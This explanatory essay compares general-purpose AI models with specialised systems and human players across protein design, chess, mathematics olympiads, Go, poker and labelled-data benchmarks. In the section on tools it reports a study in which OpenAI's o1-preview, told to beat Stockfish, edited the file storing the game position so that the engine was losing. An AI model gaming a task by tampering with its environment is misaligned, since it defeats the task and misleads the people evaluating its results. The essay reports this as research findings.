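The agents were also poor at judging their own work. Zheng tested whether established physics-based scoring programs could pick the better of two attempts by the same agent, and they did only slightly better than chance. AlphaFold gives a confidence score with each prediction. An agent that matched AlphaFold's average accuracy would still be less useful if nobody could tell which of its predictions to trust.

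### Other protein tasks

General-purpose models do much better on other work with proteins. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) counts 14 protein tasks in OpenAI's evaluation and says that the research model equalled or beat specialists on many of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* puts it more strongly, with its latest models comparable or better on most tasks, but names whole-structure prediction as a clear weakness. News reports give figures for three of the other tasks:

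| Task | General-purpose model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a given structural feature | Research model: 43.7% | RFdiffusion: 27.8% |
| Design a protein with a given overall shape | Research model: 18.9% | Proteina: 17.1% |
| Predict how a small molecule binds to a protein | GPT-6.2: about 93% | DiffDock-L: 50% |

The first row comes from what Infobae calls a preliminary analysis of 30 problems. The second covers 200 problems, and its difference of 1.8 percentage points is better read as a tie than a win. In *OpenAI*, a news report on the preprint, Kasanmascheff describes the two success rates as similar and says the team judged these designs by the proteins' predicted shapes. Software therefore scored the designs, and nobody had to make the proteins.

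All the figures come from OpenAI, which also chose the comparisons. A general-purpose model that beats one specialised system may not beat the best one. By August 2026, protein designers were already using RFdiffusion3, a later version of RFdiffusion. An independent test against the newest specialised systems could narrow or reverse the gaps in the first and third rows.

OpenAI and its research partner Onava also made some of the proteins. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 proposed three-dimensional shapes for small proteins meant to attach to five targets. A specialist model, SolubleMPNN, supplied the amino acid sequences for these shapes, and other specialist models, including Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, helped choose which candidates to test. Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their target. IT之家 reports OpenAI's caveat that the work does not show a GPT model designing proteins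 from start to finish without help from specialist models.

The 10.9% success rate therefore doesn't measure GPT-6.2 alone, and it is hard to compare with the specialised systems' results. The original RFdiffusion study reported higher success rates, but OpenAI points out that the rate depends on how strictly a team filters its designs before testing them and on what it counts as binding. A laboratory that tests only its ten most promising designs will usually report a higher rate than one that tests its best three hundred.

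In other experiments GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences itself. It redesigned the part of an antibody that recognises its target, and 128 of 182 redesigns (70%) still attached. That is much higher than 10.9%, but the task was easier in one important respect because the original antibodies already worked. Attachment is also only a first step towards a drug. Kasanmascheff notes that a protein can attach to a target without changing the target's activity.

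### Training on protein sequences

A chatbot might be good with proteins because it has read a great deal of biology, or because its developer trained it on the same kind of data as a specialised system. To distinguish between these explanations, Xinming Tu, a researcher at the company Phylo, gave language models the beginning of a protein sequence and had them continue it one amino acid at a time (*Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, 2026).

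Most leading models can recite the sequences of famous proteins, which appear in countless papers, so Tu chose 668 proteins from 167 families whose function is unknown. The proteins came from bacteria and archaea (single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria). No family had a solved structure or more than three papers about it, and no protein had a close relative in UniProt, the main public database of protein sequences. Tu cut each sequence at five points and had the model write the next ten amino acids after each cut, but scored only the first of the ten.

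He then repeated the test on shuffled copies of the same proteins. With about twenty amino acids to choose from, blind guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and a model that always names a common one does somewhat better. Shuffling preserves how common each amino acid is but destroys the order. The difference between real and shuffled accuracy therefore measures what a model knows about how proteins are put together:

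knowledge of sequences = accuracy on real proteins − accuracy on shuffled proteins

Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones, a difference of about 45 percentage points. The differences for other systems were:

| System | Kind | Real minus shuffled (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | general-purpose | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | specialist | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | specialist | 27.7 |
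| Claude Opus 5.5 | general-purpose | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | general-purpose | 9.6 |
| ESM-2 650M | specialist | 7.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | general-purpose | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | general-purpose | 0.9 |

The specialists here are protein language models, which learn only from sequences. ProGen3 and ProtGPT3 read a protein from left to right, as the test requires. ESM-2 normally sees the amino acids on both sides of a gap, and when Tu let it do so, its figure rose from 7.0 to 34.6. ESM-2 therefore does poorly in the table mostly because of the form of the question. A reader who saw only the left-to-right result might have concluded that Claude Opus 5 understands sequences better than ESM-2 does.

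Three findings support the conclusion in Tu's title. The Claude models do better on larger protein families, as would be expected if they had learned from sequence databases, which contain more examples of those families. They also succeed on families that no paper has covered, which they could hardly have learned about from the literature. Finally, Tu and the computational biologist Leo Tianlai Chen tried 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training had ended, and that shared less than half their sequence with any earlier relative. The latest Claude models could still predict them, so they had not simply memorised the answers.

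This is strong but indirect evidence that Anthropic trained recent Claude models on many protein sequences. It is weaker evidence about the other companies, because a model may have seen sequences in training yet fail to use them when asked in ordinary language. Tu partly addressed this by also having models continue raw sequence files where their interfaces allowed it, and the GPT, Gemini and open-weight models he tried still scored near zero.

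The two versions of GPT-6.2 scored 2.4 and 1.1 on Tu's test, close to what a model with no knowledge would score, yet in OpenAI's laboratory work GPT-6.2 rewrote antibodies that continued to bind. OpenAI's experiment started from proteins that already bound, while Tu's test gave the model only the first part of an obscure sequence. Knowledge of proteins seems to consist of several skills, and a model can have one without the others.

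### Recall and reasoning

Sceptics mainly object that general-purpose models recognise proteins they have seen before and do not work out how an unfamiliar chain would fold. In December 2026, Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* described a test of whether Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 could fold proteins as a human expert would. Ouyang monitored the model's written reasoning for signs that it was remembering a structure, and concluded that frontier models rely on recall rather than reasoning.

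OpenAI does have evidence that GPT-6.2 can do more than recall known sequences. Some of its laboratory tests used unpublished structures. HeadTopics reports that, of the sequences GPT-6.2 wrote for small binding proteins, 123 attached to their targets, and 38 of those shared only 30% to 50% of their amino acids with the original. For one unpublished structure, according to Infobae, the model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. A model that was only reproducing the original would not give either result. But OpenAI has not disclosed which biological data it used to train the model, and critics quoted by *Nature* say this makes recall hard to separate from the ability to handle new problems.

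"Recall" can mean two things here. A model may have memorised the structure of one particular protein, in which case it will fail on a new one. Or it may have learned patterns shared by thousands of related proteins, which it can apply to a relative that was not in its training data. Tu's 56 new proteins rule out the first explanation for Claude's success at continuing sequences, but not the second. A similar test of AlphaFold would not rule out the second either, because AlphaFold also relies on such patterns, and nobody takes this as a reason to lower its score. If Ouyang is right, his finding limits what we can infer from a general model's protein score, especially about proteins unlike any in its training data.

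Recall is a greater concern for a result that Ouyang mentions in passing. An independent group recreated the conditions of early CASP rounds and found that leading general-purpose models beat the best automated methods of the time. CASP began in 1994, so today's chatbots rank above programs that are decades old and far below AlphaFold. The result would be useful for linking chatbots to later specialised systems, because both can be compared with those old programs.

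A link is valid only if the test was equally hard for everyone who took it. The programs of the 1990s had to predict unpublished structures, but those structures have now been in public databases for about thirty years. A model that has memorised some of them takes an easier test than the original competitors did. The replay also leaves out the scientists who entered those rounds and combined software with their own judgement. The result is good evidence that chatbots have improved at this task, but it doesn't reliably show how they would have done in the original contests.

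### Specialist training inside a general model

Tu's findings raise the question of whether Claude is still a general-purpose model when it continues a protein sequence, or in effect contains a protein language model.

Two other models show how gradual the difference can be. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes GPT-4b micro, which began as a scaled-down version of the chatbot model GPT-4o. OpenAI then trained it further, mostly on protein sequences, with some biological text and structures, and calls the result a domain-specific model. In *RumiFold* (2026), Lu, Bau and Jin also started from a chat model and taught it to predict protein structures from its own internal states. RumiFold is about as accurate as SimpleFold, a dedicated folding program, and it also answers questions about proteins in ordinary language.

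A model's generality depends on what it can do, not on what data it was trained on. A chat model that learns to fold proteins becomes more general if it can still draft letters and correct programs, but narrower if it loses those abilities, even if it still replies in English. This narrowing can be gradual. One could keep adding protein data until the model could do little else, with no clear point at which it stopped being general. One would have to retest RumiFold on the other tasks to find out whether it became more general or narrower, because its folding scores measure only folding.

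How a model acquired a skill still affects what we can infer about its other skills. If Claude had become good at sequences only by becoming better at reasoning, we would expect similar progress in chemistry, genetics and perhaps law. If it became good at them because Anthropic added a large collection of sequences, the improvement may be limited to sequences. Tu's table fits the second explanation better. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are both leading general-purpose models, but their scores on this test are 44 points apart, so no single figure for general capability could predict both results.

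The same doubt applies to claims that general models are replacing specialists. A company might match AlphaFold with one model trained on a separate body of data for each field. For a customer, this could be just as good as a model that reasons out every answer, but its success would be weaker evidence of how it would do in a field for which the company had collected no data. Lu, Bau and Jin give one reason to combine the skills in one model anyway. RumiFold uses the structures it predicts when it describes what a protein does, and it set new records at predicting protein function.

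### Chess

Chess shows a similar effect of training data. *Debunking the Chessboard*, by the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, tested several OpenAI models against Stockfish at reduced strength in 2023. Acher estimated that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text instead of holding a conversation, played at about 1,750 Elo, the level of a good club player, but it made an illegal move in about 16% of its games. GPT-4, a generally more capable model, was less reliable at chess when used as a chatbot.

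Lists compiled from games between engines rate Stockfish at around 3,600, which is 1,850 points above the language model. Under the Elo formula, the language model would score about one point in 42,000 games. This figure is rough because the two ratings come from different pools of opponents, and nobody will play enough games to check it.

GPT-4 also had some specialist training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI mention in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that its training data included chess games, limited to those between players rated 1,800 or higher. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network of the type used in language models only on chess, using ten million games in which Stockfish had evaluated the positions. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, without calculating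 ahead as Stockfish does. The network had 270 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. Much of the gap between chatbots and chess engines therefore seems to come from what developers train them to do rather than from a limit of this type of network.

In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. The models could not use chess engines, and a model that failed four times to give a legal move lost the game. One entrant, Kimi K2, lost all four games of its match this way. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. No engine competed, so the tournament ranked the chatbots against each other but did not measure how far behind Stockfish they were. Models released since then may well play better.

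Stockfish cannot make an illegal move because it only considers legal ones, but part of the difficulty for a chatbot is keeping track of the board. A test that supplies a list of legal moves each turn measures something closer to chess judgement, while a test without the list also measures memory and care. Both are reasonable tests, and a chatbot could score very differently on them.

### The mathematical olympiad

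General-purpose models have come closest to specialised systems in competition mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary school students six problems, each worth seven points, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved geometry problems. According to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), together they solved four of the six and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

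A year later, a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and finished within the students' time limit. The competition's graders marked its answers. OpenAI announced that an experimental model had earned the same score, with former medallists marking its answers.

The specialists' 28 points in 2024 and the general models' 35 in 2025 came from different exams, so the scores can't be compared directly. The gold threshold was 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, which puts the specialists one point below gold and the general models exactly on it. The general models did have a clear advantage in method, since they needed no translator and took far less time.

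Harmonic, an AI company, reported that its specialised system Aristotle had solved five of the six problems on the 2025 paper with proofs in Lean. The general models also solved five. Lean proofs have the advantage that a computer can confirm they are correct without a human marker.

The question about Claude's skill with proteins also applies to how general the winning Gemini was. Google DeepMind said it had given the model a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added some hints about how to approach olympiad problems to its instructions. The model still accepted any task a user could put into words, but the company had prepared it for this kind of problem, and one should not expect it to be equally strong in subjects where it had no such preparation.

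### Models that use specialist tools

In most of the tests so far, the general-purpose model could not use the specialised system. Outside tests, there is seldom a reason for this restriction. In *As OpenAI releases GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, Buntz (2026) asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex for a viewer of protein structures. In about 11 minutes, Codex wrote a page that takes a protein's identifier, fetches AlphaFold's prediction from a public database and displays it in three dimensions with the confidence scores. A user who saw only the result might think Codex had predicted the structure, although AlphaFold had done so long before.

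An agent can also run a specialised system on a new protein. R&D World's *Cradle’s CEO on the AI agent boom* describes the usual arrangement: a general-purpose model does the reasoning, and the software around it, called a harness, gives it access to files, databases and other programs. The model could use the harness to run AlphaFold 3 or ESMFold2, read the output and decide what to do next.

Anthropic tried this on a large scale in August 2026. Claude directed a campaign to design small proteins that would attach to 15 targets, and laboratory tests confirmed at least one success for 14 of them. About 22% to 35% of the tested designs worked. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, calls the result interesting but objects to headlines that credit Claude with designing proteins. The designs came from specialist models that protein designers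 already use every day, and Claude decided which to run and what to do with the results. Anthropic had said this explicitly, and it also published its instructions to Claude, the computer output and the laboratory data.

Horsman pays particular attention to the instructions, which run to about 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and explain which programs to use, how they tend to fail, which scores to trust and how to divide the computing time. He guesses that only a couple of thousand people could have written them. The campaign also used 12,500 hours of computing on H100s, a powerful type of AI chip, and Horsman estimates that the laboratory tests cost more than $100,000. He thinks a good laboratory could have done the same work a couple of years earlier, but that someone without years of training in protein design might now be able to do it.

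The success rate therefore belongs to the combination of Claude, the specialist programs, the instructions and the computing budget. Dividing the credit requires further experiments in which one part is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude succeeds with 2% of its designs without tools, that the tools succeed with 20% when a simple fixed program runs them, and that the two together succeed with 30%. Claude's share of the 30 percentage points is then 2 if we add it first and 10 if we add it after the tools, which account for the rest.

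Neither order is more correct than the other. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to average over all possible orders, which here gives

Claude: (2 + 10)/2 = 6 points
tools: (28 + 20)/2 = 24 points

The two shares add up to the full 30 points, but their sizes depend on what the fixed program does. A better program might reach 28% with the same tools, and Claude's share would then fall to 2 points, although Claude had not changed. If an expert's 30,000 tokens of instructions determine most of the decisions, part of Claude's share also belongs to the people who wrote them. To measure how much, one could replace the instructions with a single sentence describing the goal and see how far the success rate drops.

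Which of these figures matters depends on the reader's purpose. A company that wants a protein cares about how well the combination performs and what it costs. Someone who wants to know whether Claude has learned how proteins behave needs the result without tools. Someone worried about misuse might care most about how well a person with no training would do with the combination, which the other two figures don't measure.

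Tools also change what counts as a fair test. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told AI agents to win at chess against Stockfish, a strong engine, and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that stored the position so that Stockfish was losing. If the agent had been allowed to install a second copy of Stockfish, it could have drawn most of its games by copying that program's moves. Stockfish can't edit the position file or consult another engine, so testers who compare it with such an agent have to specify which ways of winning count.

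### An order for one task

A shared test ranks systems on one task, on one date, with one set of permitted tools. The date matters because both chatbots and specialised systems keep changing. In Tu's test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.9 and was behind every specialist, while Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of all those he ran from the left. The makers of specialists can release new versions too, so a ranking from November 2026 may be wrong a few months later.

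Even within protein science, the results do not produce a single ranking. OpenAI's research model does better than RFdiffusion at building proteins around a given feature, but much worse than ESMFold2 at predicting structures. An average over the 14 tasks would again depend on how much weight each task gets.

A general-purpose model would dominate AlphaFold if it matched AlphaFold on every kind of protein without outside help. However accurate AlphaFold becomes, it cannot dominate a chatbot, because it cannot do other tasks the chatbot can, such as writing a letter. Further testing can therefore either show that the chatbot ranks higher or leave the two unranked.

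Researchers disagree about whether general language models will overtake specialised systems. Some expect them to surpass AlphaFold and similar systems eventually, according to a *Nature* report relayed by HeadTopics. Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich whom Kasanmascheff cites, expects specialised systems to stay ahead on most individual tasks. Horsman agrees, partly because the developers of such systems often have private data. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, says key stages of the work still need specialised systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*.

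A chatbot that can run AlphaFold matches AlphaFold's accuracy whenever it runs the program correctly and passes on the answer unchanged. If chatbots are ranked together with their tools, it would therefore rank level with AlphaFold at predicting protein structures and above it at everything else. But so would a much weaker chatbot with the same access, so this ranking is a very poor measure of how capable either chatbot is.

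## Contests with human players

Tests given to both chatbots and specialised systems compare machines with other machines. The clearest comparisons with people come from games, where a person and a program play under the same rules. The rules determine the winner, so nobody has to judge how well either played.

### Two champions

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, 3½–2½ in a six-game match in New York in May 1997. The program won two games, lost one and drew three, all at normal tournament speed. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. The rules let IBM's team adjust the program between games. IBM declined to play a third match.

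AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in Seoul in March 2016 and won four of the five games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gives the time limit as two hours, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds per move.

The programs and their human opponents played by the same rules but with different resources. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), count 480 custom-designed chips in Deep Blue, and 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors in the AlphaGo that played Lee. A match therefore tests a program together with its hardware, though few people would call this unfair.

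Both scores are weak statistical evidence that the machine was the stronger player. If two players are equally strong, each has a 50% chance of winning at least two of three decisive games, and about a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five. On the Elo scale, the results put Deep Blue about 58 points above Kasparov and AlphaGo about 240 points above Lee, both with wide margins of error.

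A match against one champion also doesn't show that a program would beat everyone else, because a much weaker player may know how to use a weakness that the champion never found. The usual argument is that the program would beat the other players because the champion does. This assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. Strength is roughly transitive among human chess players, judging by how well ratings predict their results, but a program with such a weakness may be an exception.

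### Poker and luck

Chance plays almost no part in chess or Go, but in poker the better player can easily lose for days. In no-limit Texas hold'em, players combine private cards with shared ones and may bet all their chips. Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus to play the six-player form and tested it against professionals who had each won more than $1 million.

In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days, each day against five professionals from a pool of 13. They played under fixed aliases, so they could study each opponent's habits, and they divided $50,000 according to their results. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet). Facebook, which developed the program with Carnegie Mellon University, puts this at about $5 a hand if each chip is worth a dollar.

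That figure has already been corrected for luck with a method called AIVAT, which estimates how much the cards and other chance events favoured the program and subtracts that from its winnings. If Pluribus wins 20 big blinds on a hand where the cards alone were worth 15, AIVAT counts a gain of 5. The corrections average zero over all possible deals, so they don't favour either side. Calculating them requires knowing how the player would have acted with other cards, which researchers know for a program but not for a person.

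The average of 48 still had a standard error of 25, and a program that only broke even would do this well by luck about 3% of the time. Halving the standard error would have taken four times as many hands, or 48 days at the same pace.

The result shows that Pluribus beat the professionals as a group. In poker, one player's winnings are the others' losses, so the five professionals together lost what Pluribus won. One of them could have lost heavily while another won more than Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm could not work out reliable win rates for the individual professionals, because AIVAT does not work for people.

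In a second experiment, which did give individual results, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Elias holds the record for World Poker Tour titles and Ferguson has won six World Series of Poker events. Elias lost 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 22, and Ferguson lost 25, with a standard error of 20. A player exactly as good as Pluribus would do at least as badly as Ferguson about 11% of the time. Sandholm calls the program's performance superhuman. The results support that claim well for elite professionals in general, but showing that Pluribus outperforms every one of them would take many more hands.

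### Ratings beyond the human range

Chess programs have improved so much since 1997 that we now learn little about them from matches against people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* compares ratings instead. The leading engine on one list had a rating of 3643 in 2024, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. Under the Elo formula, this 761-point gap gives the engine an expected score of about 0.988. The paper calls this an expected win rate of 98.8%, but the score also includes draws. A player of Carlsen's strength would score about 1.2 points in 100 games, perhaps from two or three draws and no wins.

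The two ratings come from separate pools whose players rarely play each other, so the gap between them is uncertain. The person would score 6.6 points in 100 games if the engine list's ratings are 300 points too high, and 0.2 if they are 300 points too low. The engine is far ahead in either case, but the third digit of 0.988 has little meaning.

Wang and colleagues estimated how KataGo, a free Go program that learned by playing against itself, compares with the best human players. They started with another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. They assumed ELF OpenGo would beat the world's best player, rated 3,845, at least nine times in ten, which gives it a rating of about 4,245. They then used games between programs to compare ELF OpenGo with an early KataGo network, and that network with the strongest KataGo network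 of 2022.

The last step was to account for search, in which KataGo looks ahead before each move. Each "visit" examines one more position. Without search, the 2022 network was estimated to play at the level of a weak professional. With 512 visits per move, its estimated rating was 4,500, over 600 points above the top human player.

People took part in only the first step of this chain. A 20–0 record alone is consistent with a true win rate as low as 83%, which corresponds to a lead of about 280 points instead of 400. Some of those professionals were also well below the world's best. A lower starting figure would reduce every later figure by the same amount.

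The choice of starting point can matter even more. Wang and colleagues also estimated the strength of a copy of AlphaZero from its games against weak programs whose level among human players was roughly known. Three comparisons gave ratings of 3,813 (close to the world's best player), 3,419 (about the top 100) and 3,174 (about the top 300). A chain of comparisons through several versions of AlphaGo put the program slightly above Lee Sedol. These estimates leave it unclear whether that copy of AlphaZero was superhuman.

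When a program is clearly stronger than every human player, games against people cannot show how much stronger it is. Suppose two engines are 1,000 and 1,400 rating points above the best player. In 100 games, that player would expect to score 0.3 points against the first and 0.03 against the second, and would usually score nothing against either. Yet the second engine would score about 91 points out of 100 against the first. "Superhuman" describes both engines. Google DeepMind's safety paper similarly uses the word for both Deep Blue, which may have been only slightly better than Kasparov, and the engines of 2024.

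Go offers a partial solution, because a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Wang and colleagues estimate that a professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose, even to the best program. The best program's lead is therefore smaller than nine stones. Testers could measure it in stones, a unit Go players already use, by reducing the handicap until the two sides win equally often.

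### Beating KataGo

Wang and colleagues also trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played about a million games against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves in those games. It could also query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The first version exploited a quirk of the rules to get KataGo to pass too early when it played without search. After the researchers blocked that trick, a second version exploited a more serious weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often does not detect the danger until one move before the capture.

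This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting well beyond human strength. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the adversary. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies a lead of about 620 points, which would give it a rating above 5,100. At that rating, it would be practically unbeatable for any person.

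People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, playing without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a bot based on KataGo. He even beat a top-ranked KataGo bot after giving it nine extra stones. Other players have since used the ring to defeat several other leading Go programs.

### How far defences helped

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. In one, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. They then trained a fresh adversary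 against each defended program.

| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022 network) | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 network) | 4,096 | 75% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
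| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against known attacks. The original adversary lost all 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. New attacks also required more computing power and became less reliable. One adversary trained from an early starting point won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

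Most of the new attacks still used a ring, but changed its size or the stones inside it, which a person would see as minor variations on one trick. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. This attack won 91% of games against a December 2023 network using 512 visits, but it did less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

The vision transformer is harder to compare with the others. It had far less training than KataGo, and its adversary used more than four times as much computing power as the program it attacked. But its defeat suggests that the old type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, because a program that practises only against itself may never learn to judge positions it has no reason to create.

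Researchers have since looked for faster ways to find such weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a game-playing system makes mistakes. Unlike the attack on KataGo, it does not require training an opponent first.

### On average and against every opponent

The KataGo results show the difference between being superhuman on average, over the opponents a program normally plays, and being superhuman against every opponent. Suppose a program plays 1,000 people equally often. It wins 99.9% of its games against 999 of them, and 5% against one player who knows how to build the ring. Its average win rate is 99.8%, and its worst-case win rate is 5%.

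Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if its worst performance is better than ordinary human performance. A system fails their test if an observer could find a moment in the game at which a reasonably skilled person, taking over, would consistently do much better. KataGo fails even when the standard is amateur play. An amateur who took over in a ring position would capture the stones inside the ring and save the game almost every time.

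The trained adversary is arguably an unfair test of KataGo. No champion has ever had to face an opponent who practised a million times against a frozen copy of them, and such an opponent might well find bad habits in Lee Sedol too. People also learn from a defeat, whereas the KataGo in these tests repeated its mistake for as long as the match lasted. The objection applies much less to Pelrine, who learned the trick from game records, as players do when they prepare for a human opponent.

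The top level in Google DeepMind's table requires that a system "outperforms 100% of humans", which can be read in two ways. KataGo does not qualify if this means winning against each person, because some people can beat it regularly. It probably does qualify if theKataGo results only have to be better than each person's against the same range of opponents. Pelrine, for example, can beat KataGo but would not match its results against top professionals.

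Brown and Sandholm explain that two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss have a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, provided the rules favour neither side. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose at random, with equal odds for each option. A chess or Go program that had found such a strategy could not have a weakness like the ring. But training by self-play may not find one, and in a six-player game even an exact solution would not give the same protection.

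Pluribus won at a fairly steady rate over the 12 days, which Brown and Sandholm take as a sign that the professionals found no weakness to exploit. That is reasonable evidence, but only for 12 days of play by people who had no copy of the program to practise on. Go players had used KataGo for about three years, to play against and to analyse games, before Wang and colleagues published their attack on it.

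### People improve too

The human standard also changes over time, so a claim that a program is superhuman needs a date. Programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II beat top players, but Brown and Sandholm report that people learned to beat the programs after more experience against them.

Go professionals have also learned from the programs. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured their "tension", which is high when many groups of stones and disputed areas depend on each other, so that one move can affect several fights at once. Tension stayed roughly level until 2007 and began to rise after 2008, when Go programs were improving but still much weaker than AlphaGo. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled at a level higher than before and close to the engines'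 own.

Beginners' games have more tension than masters' games, and random moves produce even more, so more tension does not mean better play. The study is better evidence that professionals have changed their style than that they have become stronger. As evidence of greater strength, Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier research that links exposure to AI with better and more original moves. Their own data suggest that professionals now enter more complicated positions but still make more errors as the fights accumulate.

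If every professional became 100 points stronger, their ratings would not show it, because the gaps between them would stay the same. AlphaGo's four wins in 2016 were against a professional who had grown up without strong programs to learn from. A program that was only slightly better than the best players of that year might lose to the best players of 2026.

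## Comparisons on data that people have labelled

In chess and Go, the rules decide who won. Most other tasks need an answer key, which people usually write if no laboratory experiment can supply one. Doctors label scans as healthy or diseased, and crowd workers (people doing small paid jobs online) label film reviews as positive or negative. A system that is better than these people loses marks wherever it is right and they were wrong. Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that data judged by experts is a good test while people still lead, but not beyond that point.

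### An answer key with mistakes

Suppose one expert, who is right 90% of the time, writes the answer key for 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The key then has 100 mistakes. A perfect system is marked wrong on those 100 questions and scores 90%.

If a second expert of equal skill takes the test, and the two make their mistakes independently, they will both be right on about 810 questions and both wrong on about 10. Each question has only two possible answers, so when both experts are wrong, they give the same answer. The second expert therefore agrees with the key on about 820 questions and scores about 82%.

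A system of accuracy a agrees with the key when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

A system that is right 95% of the time therefore scores only 86%, but any score above 82% means the system is more accurate than the expert who wrote the key.

This inference fails if the system shares the expert's mistakes. Suppose a system learned from thousands of the same expert's labels and gets 120 of the 1,000 questions wrong, including 80 that the expert also got wrong. It disagrees with the key on only 60 questions, the 40 that only the system got wrong and the 20 that only the expert got wrong. It scores 94%, higher than a perfect system would, although it is less accurate than the expert.

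Shared mistakes cause the opposite error. If half of each expert's mistakes are on the same blurred or misleading images, the two experts agree 90% of the time instead of 82%. The system with 95% accuracy and independent mistakes still scores 86%, so it now appears worse than a person.

If the questions are yes-or-no, testers can get around this problem by finding the true answers only where the system and the key disagree. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those questions don't affect which is more accurate. Whichever is right on more than half of the disagreements is more accurate, whether or not they share mistakes. The system with 95% accuracy and independent mistakes disagrees with the key on 140 questions and is right on 95 of them. A hospital could settle such disagreements with biopsies, without having to biopsy every patient in the test.

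### Certifying a system without the true answers

Often nobody can find the true answers, even for the disagreements. For such cases, *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) calculates an upper bound on the average person's accuracy and a lower bound on the system's. If the system's lower bound is above the average person's upper bound, the system is more accurate.

The limit for people comes from how often they agree. Two people who are both right give the same answer, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that when one person is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual, because easy questions are easy for everyone. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. For people of equal skill, it follows that

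accuracy of the average person ≤ √(average agreement between two people)

The two experts in the example agree 82% of the time, so their accuracy can be at most √0.82, or 90.6%. Their actual accuracy is 90%. A more rigorous version of the limit also holds for people of unequal skill. It includes each person's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes the limit higher, especially when there are few people.

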